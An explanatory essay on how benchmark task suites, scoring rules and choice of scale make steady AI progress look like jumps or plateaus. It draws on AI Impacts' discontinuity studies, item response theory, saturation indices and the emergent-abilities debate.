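# How the choice of task suite shapes measured discontinuities in AI capability

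## What counts as a sudden jump, and what a task suite is

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can give the same test to different models, including models from different years. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to chemistry, and its score is the percentage of correct answers. In other benchmarks, a model has to repair software and earns the point only if the repaired program passes a set of checks. To measure capability more generally, researchers have to combine many such tasks and decide which to include, how much each counts and what earns a point. These tasks, weights and scoring rules make up a task suite.

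Whether progress looks sudden or steady depends on the shape of a curve, and the task suite determines what the vertical axis measures. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST published with draft guidance in January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that is particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but that cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

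Time horizon and pretraining loss work differently from a plain percentage. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any later one.

### Saturation

Benchmarks become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. That maximum may be well below 100%, since some questions have wrong answer keys. If the top scores are indistinguishable but far below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

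Their index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. For example, a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the error of the gap is about 4 points, R is about 0.5, and the index is about 0.78, in the band they label high.

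Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 reached that band or the one above it. The index measures only how closely the models' scores bunch together, so a benchmark on which five models are all stuck at 40% can score as high as one on which they all reach 95%. The bands also depend on the square-root adjustment. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their ranking hardly changed. It is fair to say that about half the benchmarks have lost much of their power to separate the best models, but not that those models have mastered about half of them.

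When models saturate a test, developers move on to others. Several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on it or on the mathematics test MATH-500, though they may also have had commercial reasons. A long record of AI progress therefore combines results from different tests, because a saturated test cannot show even a large jump.

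### Sizing a jump in years

The most developed definition of a jump comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts is a research group that studied past inventions in order to judge how abruptly AI might advance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

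size = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, if a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, the size of the discontinuity is zero.

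The measured size of a jump, in years ahead of trend, depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend and on the metric. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead on an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which fits the naval data better. Nuclear weapons put explosive power per unit of weight about seven thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities) also excludes the first step from zero, which would count as infinitely many years of progress, and quantities that nobody is trying to improve.

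The method of sizing jumps carries over to AI quite well, but the thresholds do not. Disputes about AI models concern jumps worth months of progress, while even a moderate discontinuity requires ten years' worth. The evaluation organisation METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Ten years at that pace is about 17 doublings, so a model would have to handle tasks some 145,000 times longer than its predecessor's to count as a moderate discontinuity.

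The suite also limits how large a jump anyone can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite made up mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with it. METR added the warning in May 2026, in the same update that added Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model at the centre of the leading recent dispute about jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching 16 hours from there would take a sevenfold increase, or about 20 months of progress at the original pace. If GPT-5's immediate successor had jumped further than that, the suite could not have measured its horizon reliably.

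### The chess jump of 2008

AI Impacts illustrates its definition with computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another and published their Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score against the other. The top program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984 and 2935 at the end of 2007, a rise of about 57 Elo points a year. A year later, the top program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3238.

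That gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of earlier progress, so the group's page on AGI describes a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study of the same list, gives four years and the date 2008. The figures are compatible because the later method subtracts the year that passed between the two ratings. Both are well short of the ten-year threshold, and the jump attracted notice only because the rest of the record is so regular.

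The jump reflected a real gain in software, inflated by a change of hardware. Grace noted in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that the SSDF had switched its testing computers at the same time. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists that kept their hardware unchanged also recorded a large jump when Rybka 3 appeared, but it was roughly 120 points smaller than the SSDF's. A contributor to *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, cited SSDF matches in which Rybka 3 on the old machine scored 20 to 19 and 20 to 20 against two strong rivals on the new one. Matches of about forty games leave a wide margin of error, but these also point to a real software gain.

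Subtracting the 120 points leaves 183, which is a little over three years of progress at the earlier rate, or about two years ahead of the trend. This estimate is rough, because the earlier trend also includes hardware upgrades. The list's leaders had all run on the same model of 1200 MHz processor since 2001, so when the testers bought new machines, several years of gradual improvement in computers entered the record in a single update. The machine is as much a part of the test conditions as the opponents are, and anyone who looked only at the ratings would have credited the whole rise to the program.

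### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The chess record is one of 21 case studies, which together cover 38 trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions for cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and talking to acquaintances. It also searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then pursued the cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data.

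*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in those 38 trends, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, since one event can disturb several trends: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor that worked at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. Neither AI trend in the set contained even a moderate discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, and the contest had two years of earlier results to extrapolate from.

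AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends. It calls this figure a loose upper bound on the chance that a technology will jump, because the set was heavily skewed towards technologies that people had proposed for seeming to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, uses a less biased sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in the question. Sempere judged that 12 had undergone a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would pass as large and robust on closer study, which gives 4 in 50, which he rounds to roughly 10%. His data are less careful than AI Impacts', however, since he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement. Nobody has combined a neutral sample with careful data, so the base rate remains uncertain, though it is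 probably well below a third.

Trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, had more discontinuities, which is perhaps a more useful finding for AI. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Such features are desirable but are not the product's main purpose, and a builder can often set a record by sacrificing something else. The Paris Gun shot 25 miles into the air, while the previous record that Grace knew of was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

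### Jump, acceleration and surprise

People who call progress "discontinuous" may mean that one advance came far ahead of trend, that the pace has permanently increased, or that they did not expect it. Each of these can be true without the others.

Chess had a jump without acceleration. After 2008, the leading rating on the Swedish list hardly moved for five years, and at the end of 2013 it stood at 3241, slightly below where the old trend would have put it. Land speed records accelerated around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. *METR Time Horizons* also claims an acceleration, with horizons now growing tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. Jumps and accelerations tend to occur together. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and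 in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Whether a development is surprising depends on the observer and on which trends they follow. The intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, but Grace argues that people could have predicted it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a ballistic missile has to fly very fast to reach another continent, so the record was certain to jump once rockets had the range. Conversely, smooth progress may surprise nearly everyone. A commenter on Sempere's essay asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

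### Where a gain in ability would appear

Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at some underlying skill. If the standard benchmarks test that skill heavily and still contain tasks that earlier models failed, scores jump and the model lands ahead of trend. If the benchmarks barely test the skill, or are saturated, the curve stays smooth. The gain then shows up as early generalisation, where the model succeeds at tasks that matter in practice but that few suites contain, sooner than expected from the benchmark trend. The underlying change may be the same in both cases, and whether an observer reports a jump or early generalisation depends on the tasks used.

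A jump can be large on one task suite and absent on another. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its measure, puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research tasks. If horizons double every seven months, visual computer use lags by three to four years. A single release that closed this gap would produce an enormous jump on a suite of visual tasks, but the jump would not appear on a suite of software tasks. Readers of Sempere's essay had already discussed this problem in the case of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One argued that GPT-3 was a textbook case of continuous progress because its pretraining loss had followed a known law. Another replied that a model can be continuous in pretraining loss and still be a discontinuity in reasoning or in writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 was one.

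The difference affects how people prepare for dangerous AI. AI Impacts argues that a large discontinuity on the way to advanced AI would make sudden shifts of power more likely, including one party gaining a decisive advantage. In that case, it argues, research should concentrate on preparation and warning rather than on when present trends will reach human level. An evaluator who trusts a trend can estimate when models will become dangerous in some respect and have tests and safeguards ready by then, and a government can legislate to the same timetable. If jumps are likely, both need the safeguards in place well before the estimated date. Early generalisation instead calls for testing each new model on work that the standard suites leave out.

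## How the mix of tasks turns steady gains into jumps or plateaus

A benchmark score is a count of successes, so it depends on how many tasks lie within a model's reach as well as on how able the model is. Researchers separate the two with an item response model, a tool from educational testing that places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. In its usual form, a model's chance of success at a task is

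success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and a is the steepness, which governs how quickly success gives way to failure as tasks get harder. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 3, a model succeeds 95% of the time at tasks one unit below its ability and 5% of the time at tasks one unit above it. With a = 1, the same two chances are 73% and 27%.

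*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits the formula to Rasch, who in 1960 gave every question the same steepness, and to Lord, who in 1980 let the steepness vary between questions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) apply the curve to whole benchmarks. They assume that a score rises roughly in proportion to capability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and they chose an S-shaped curve because it flattens gradually at both ends.

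Real tasks fit the formula less neatly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that steepness varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. Two equally able models may also succeed at different tasks, which a single ability number doesn't capture. Still, the formula is good enough to show how a suite can turn a steady gain into a jump or a plateau.

### Three suites and one steady gain

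A suite's score is the average chance of success over its tasks. When ability rises slightly, each task raises the score in proportion to a × p × (1 − p), where p is the model's current chance of success on that task. With a = 3, this product is 0.75 for a task exactly at the model's ability, 0.14 for one a unit away and less than 0.01 for one two units away. Tasks that are much too easy or too hard therefore add almost nothing to the rise, and the score rises fastest when ability passes through the difficulties where the suite has the most tasks. For the same reason, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, a question gives the most information about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

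Suppose that ability rises by exactly one unit with each release, from 0 to 6, and that a = 3 for every task. Suite 1 has all its tasks at difficulty 3. Suite 2 has equal numbers of tasks at difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Suite 3 has half its tasks at 0 and half at 6. The scores, in per cent, are:

| Ability of the release | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite 1 (all at 3) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
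| Suite 2 (evenly spread) | 8 | 21 | 36 | 50 | 64 | 79 | 92 |
| Suite 3 (half at 0, half at 6) | 25 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 75 |

The same steady gain in ability produces a sudden jump on suite 1, a nearly straight line on suite 2, and a long plateau followed by a jump on suite 3. Someone who followed only suite 3 would have reported that progress had stopped for three releases, even though ability was still rising at the same rate.

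AI Impacts' method of sizing jumps does not correct for the effect of the task mix. On suite 1, scores rose by about 2.4 points per release up to ability 2 and then by 45 points in one release. That gain would have taken 19 releases at the earlier rate, so the new model is 18 releases ahead of trend. On suite 2, the same model is almost exactly on trend. On suite 3, the size of the final jump depends on where the trend line starts. The last model is 3 releases ahead of a line drawn from the first release and 26 ahead of a line drawn from the start of the plateau.

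Scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, followed a full S-curve. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose by more than 42 points in about three years, then by less than 4 in the next two. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and the slowdown would have appeared even if models had kept improving as fast as before. At the low end, random guessing earns 25%, which hides differences among weak models such as GPT-2, which scored 32.4%.

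Few suites have an even difficulty distribution. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the formula to the answers of 29 models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU. Difficulties ran from −2.06 to 5.67, with a median of 0.41, so half the questions lie in the lowest 2.5 units of that range and the other half in the remaining 5.3. If steepness were similar throughout, steady gains in ability would raise scores about twice as fast in the lower part of the range as in the upper part, and progress would appear to slow down.

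### Tasks with many steps

Besides the distribution of difficulty, the number of steps in each task can also bend the curve. Many practical tasks consist of a chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability p to the power n. Over 30 steps, the success rate is about 4% when p is 90%, 21% when p is 95%, and 55% when p is 98%.

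Two evaluators could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same three models without either making a mistake. Progress appears to slow on a suite of single steps, where the gains are 5 points and then 3, but to speed up on a suite of 30-step tasks, where the gains are 17 points and then 33. The same arithmetic is one possible explanation for some emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

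Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reverse the calculation to find how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate s. With a reliability of p per step, the length is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, a reliability of 90% per step allows between 6 and 7 steps, 98% allows 34, 99% allows 69, and 99.9% allows 693. They conclude that exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete, like the growth METR reported, is compatible with ever smaller gains in reliability per step.

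The formula assumes that reliability stays constant through the task and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, a model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The task required no knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model tested without written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant reliability of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

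To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often a model made mistakes at turn 100. Accuracy still declined somewhat when the history had no errors, so length also contributed. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier errors, and one of them, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These 2025 results come from a deliberately simple task, but they show that a model's reliability on single steps may be a poor guide to its performance on long chains.

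*h1* (2025) reports that a model trained on single school mathematics problems solved 86.8% of them. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved 57% of chains of four such problems, but it solved only 6.7%. Training on longer chains helped where better accuracy on single problems had not. A jump on long tasks may therefore come from a small improvement in every step, or from better tracking of the work across steps, which a suite of single-step tasks would not measure. Scores on the long tasks alone do not distinguish between the two.

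The scoring rule also affects how large a gain appears. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes software that keeps track of a task's state for a model during long computer work. With Alibaba's model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the software raised the share of tasks fully completed from 2.8% to 8.3%, and the score with partial credit from 21.5% to 35.2%. The relative gain is larger for full completion (about threefold, against 1.6-fold), but the gain in percentage points is larger with partial credit (13.7, against 5.5). Either result can therefore be reported as a leap, depending on whether the gain is given as a ratio or in points.

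A change in the step limit alone can produce a jump. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. If the organisers had raised the limit from 100 to 200 between two model releases, scores would have risen by 32 points even if the newer model were no better than the older one.

### Suites made of questions that models fail

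Benchmark builders want tests that today's models cannot pass, so they often try candidate questions on existing models and discard those the models answer correctly. This makes sense for a test that has to last, but it changes the pattern of scores over time.

Suppose the builders of the evenly spread suite 2 try every question once on the release with ability 3 and keep only the ones it fails. That release scores zero by construction, but it scores about 10% if it takes the new test again, because it failed some of the questions by bad luck. The seven releases in order now score about 0, 0, 1, 10, 30, 57 and 84%. Each release gained about 14 points on the original suite, but on the filtered one, scores stay near zero for three releases and then rise by up to 27 points per release. The rise begins with the release used for filtering, so a historian of AI might well credit that release, or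 the one after it, with a breakthrough.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of such filtering. This benchmark from Google researchers consists of tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question then got several variants that changed the names or layout but kept the logic, and a variant also qualified only if some model got it wrong. The researchers dropped ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three of four people could solve. This left 136 families of four questions, 544 in all.

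The filter was mild, since one mistake by the weakest of the five models was enough to admit a question. Models also improved quickly. The team wrote the questions between May and July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in the published results came out later. The five best models now answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not estimate how often the models fail at everyday requests, because the questions are a selection of known weak points.

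A stricter scoring of the same answers gave a model credit for a family only if it got all four questions right on all four tries. On this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%. The gap between these two was 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on a single try.

Here the simple formula for chains gives too low a figure, whereas it gave too high a figure for the mathematics problems in *h1*. Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate of 97.8% per try to the sixteenth power gives about 70%, but its actual score was 92.4%. Its mistakes are not independent, because it repeatedly fails the same few questions. Allowing four tries at a question raises its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed every time and half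 from questions that it sometimes got right. The size of a jump on a test of consistency therefore depends on whether a new model has overcome particular weaknesses or become steadier in general, which is hard to tell from the usual single-try score.

### Which benchmarks last

Saturation is the far end of the same curve, where no tasks remain near the ability of the best models. Akhtar and colleagues also asked which design choices delay saturation. They began with 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports by major developers from 2022 to 2025 and added others from widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear documentation and current results, then filled gaps, such as languages other than English, to reach the sample of 60.

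Several popular safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real benefit. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

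Age and size had the most consistent association with saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this difference on its own was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but part of that result comes from how the index is calculated. The earlier example, a test with 10,000 questions and top scores of 92% and 90%, had an index of 0.78. With 160,000 questions and the same scores, the error would halve and the index would fall to 0.38, moving the test from the high band to the moderate one. The extra questions would make small differences easier to detect without giving models more room to improve.

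Akhtar and colleagues combined these factors in a regression that did not include the spread of difficulty, which should matter a good deal. Suite 1 goes from 5% to 95% in two releases, while suite 2 still separates the models at the end of the series. Changing the scoring rule can also make a saturated test useful again. If we count each question family as one question, the saturation index for Humanity's First Exam is roughly 0.89 when scoring single tries and 0.48 when scoring consistency. The same set of answers therefore makes the test look highly saturated under the first rule and only moderately saturated under the second.

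### Whether capability has a scale at all

The choice of suite can greatly change the shape of the curve. Two essays from 2026 argue that switching to a scale on which equal distances represent equal gains can't solve this problem, because no such scale is available for AI capability.

In *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, Vaintrob (2026) argues that when a benchmark reports the fraction of assorted tasks completed, the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. A ten-point gain early on may therefore represent quite different progress from a ten-point gain later. Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one, its training may have improved its mathematical ability in general, or it may have supplied one missing skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. The score would be the same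 either way. She accepts such scores for rough rankings and for recording when a model first does something, but not for judging whether progress has jumped or slowed. She is more comfortable with measures in natural units, such as time horizons or the profits an AI agent earns.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the objection to those measures. We can use a thermometer to say how much hotter one day is than another because each degree is the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. Test scores lack that property. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. That conclusion would be justified only if the score almost perfectly tracked what the test measures, and what the test measures were almost identical to the ability we care about.

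Lewis argues that natural units have the same problem, because a unit of time need not be a unit of capability. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step between them would exceed all earlier progress in AI, which he finds implausible.

The choice of scale can remove a jump or create an acceleration. Converting the unrounded suite 1 scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, gives −9, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 9, which form a straight line. The model that was 18 releases ahead of trend is now exactly on it. On a scale that doubles with each unit of ability, the seven releases score 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the last gain is larger than all the earlier ones together. The measurements are the same in both cases, so anyone who says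 that progress has accelerated needs to give a reason for preferring one scale to another.

Some scales are still better than others. A reader of Vaintrob's essay asked when it is safe to predict that straight lines will stay straight. Anyone can find a scale that straightens a record after the fact, so a practical test is to fix the scale in advance and see whether the line stays straight. If it does so for years, a sudden departure from it shows that something has changed, though it may be the tests rather than the models. Lewis grants that people can sometimes compare gaps without a unit. For example, the United States and North Korea plainly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. His argument defeats precise claims about the size of a gain in general capability, but not rough ones.

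### What survives a change of scale

Stretching or compressing a scale, for example by converting per cent to log-odds, never changes the order of the scores. The date at which later models first match a given score therefore stays the same. If a model scores 50% in January and the first rival reaches 50% in September, the lag is eight months on any scale that preserves order.

Time ahead of trend is less reliable than the lag between two actual models, because it depends on the shape assumed for the earlier trend, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. Suppose rivals matched each of five successive leading models within six months, but took eighteen months to match the sixth. That lag would be evidence of an unusually large advance whatever scale was used to measure capability. It wouldn't prove a jump by itself, because the rivals might have slowed down.

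Comparisons of how long different developers take to cross the same range of scores are equally robust. If one company's models go from 30% to 70% on a benchmark in three months and another's take two years, the benchmark's difficulty distribution cannot explain the difference, because no single rescaling of the scores could make both companies' progress steady at the same pace.

Even these comparisons fail where the suite has no tasks at the relevant difficulty. On suite 3, the models with abilities 2, 3 and 4 score within a quarter of a point of one another, so ordinary measurement error would often make the weakest of the three appear to match the strongest. Rescaling the scores cannot recover a difference the suite did not detect.

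Changing the weights of different skills is more serious, because it can reverse the ranking of the models. Suppose a leading model scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in vision. Six months later a rival scores 92 and 30, and a year after that another scores 94 and 42. If the two skills count equally, the leader averages 60 and the first rival 61, so the lag is six months. If vision counts for three-quarters of the average, the leader scores 50, the first rival 45.5 and the second rival 55, so the lag is eighteen months.

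Such reversals occur in real results. In the consistency scores of Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 93.3% to 83.3% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but trails it by 47.9% to 62.4% on vision. In a suite of just these two kinds of task, Hydrogen would lead if more than about 59% of the tasks were of the first kind, though the margins of error overlap, so the exact threshold means little. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests models on phone apps, found a different leader at each length of task: GPT-5.5 on tasks of up to five steps, Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks of six to ten, and Gemini 3 Pro on longer ones. The mix of short and long tasks therefore determines which of the three sets the record that later models have to match.

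## Experiments on models of increasing size

Developers often train a family of models that share a design and most of their training data but differ in size. Giving the same test to every model in a family is a cleaner experiment than comparing public releases, because little besides size changes from one model to the next. Size can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The debate over these experiments took shape in 2022 with models that are now long out of date, but most arguments about sudden jumps in AI still draw on it.

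### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that as language models grew, their loss on a broad range of text fell predictably, along a simple curve, and their performance on many tasks tended to improve with it. Performance on a single task, however, could be unpredictable, staying close to zero through several increases in size and then rising sharply.

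One example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion model got 80%. On MMLU, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, a little better than guessing, while the 280-billion version scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

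Ganguli and colleagues compared this with the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as an average over a season. Any one task covers a tiny part of what a model can do, so performance on it can change quickly while overall capability changes slowly. They added that the tasks people usually measure are not the only ones that matter.

These families included few large models, so it is hard to tell how abrupt the jumps were. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher had none between 7 and 280 billion. If DeepMind had also trained models of 20, 60 and 120 billion parameters, the same rise on MMLU might have looked gradual.

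### How many BIG-bench tasks jumped

The term "emergent abilities" became standard for such cases after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected examples from five main model families (GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA and PaLM). In each example, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. Wei extended the list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* and expected further scaling to produce more.

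Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. Contributors submitted the tasks and chose keywords to describe them, such as "common sense" or "multilingual". Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of the tasks by hand, according to how performance changed with size:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
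| Steady improvement | 58 | 28% |
| Near chance at every size | 45 | 21% |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to size | 40 | 19% |

About a third of the tasks therefore showed emergence, but this share reflects the collection as much as the models. The group with steady improvement includes five versions of one simple arithmetic task, each of which counts as much as any other task. The share also depends on which models had been tested. Only 25 tasks (12%) showed emergence with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and another 42 did with PaLM. The 45 tasks on which no model beat chance could still show emergence with later models.

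The sorting involved judgement as well. Wei and colleagues put a task about the periodic table in the steady group, but Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the original BIG-bench study had listed identifying chemical elements among the tasks with unpredictable jumps. A task's subject was also a poor guide to whether performance on it would jump. Analogies and social reasoning had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, whereas arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share.

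Selection also helped produce at least one jump outside BIG-bench. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, using questions chosen adversarially against GPT-3, and no version of GPT-3 beat chance on it. Gopher beat chance only at its largest size, by more than 20 points. Scores on the filtered version of suite 2 also stayed flat and then rose.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a model's chance of getting each token (a word or part of one) right improves smoothly with size, and that researchers create a jump by giving credit only for a perfect answer. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps.

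The argument works fairly well for GPT-3's addition results. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The last rise is still the largest, at 50 points, but it came with a 13-fold increase in size. That is about 13 points per doubling of size, compared with at least 9 for the previous step.

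Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the researchers counted only exactly correct answers, performance jumped at the largest size. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

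They also found that the small models' scores of zero came partly from short tests. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, every model performed above chance even under exact scoring, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the argument predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for other model families. BIG-bench had 39 preferred metrics, and the jumps that Wei had listed by hand appeared under only four of them. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of those jumps: exact string match, which requires a perfect answer, and multiple choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability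 a model gives and the actual outcome, and the jumps disappeared. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the multiple choice grade from 0 to 1, but improves the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the choice of metric causes the jumps. If most BIG-bench tasks used one of those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. The other 8% are not necessarily real, since they might disappear under a different metric. The rescored outputs are better evidence because only the metric changed, while the models, tasks and answers stayed the same.

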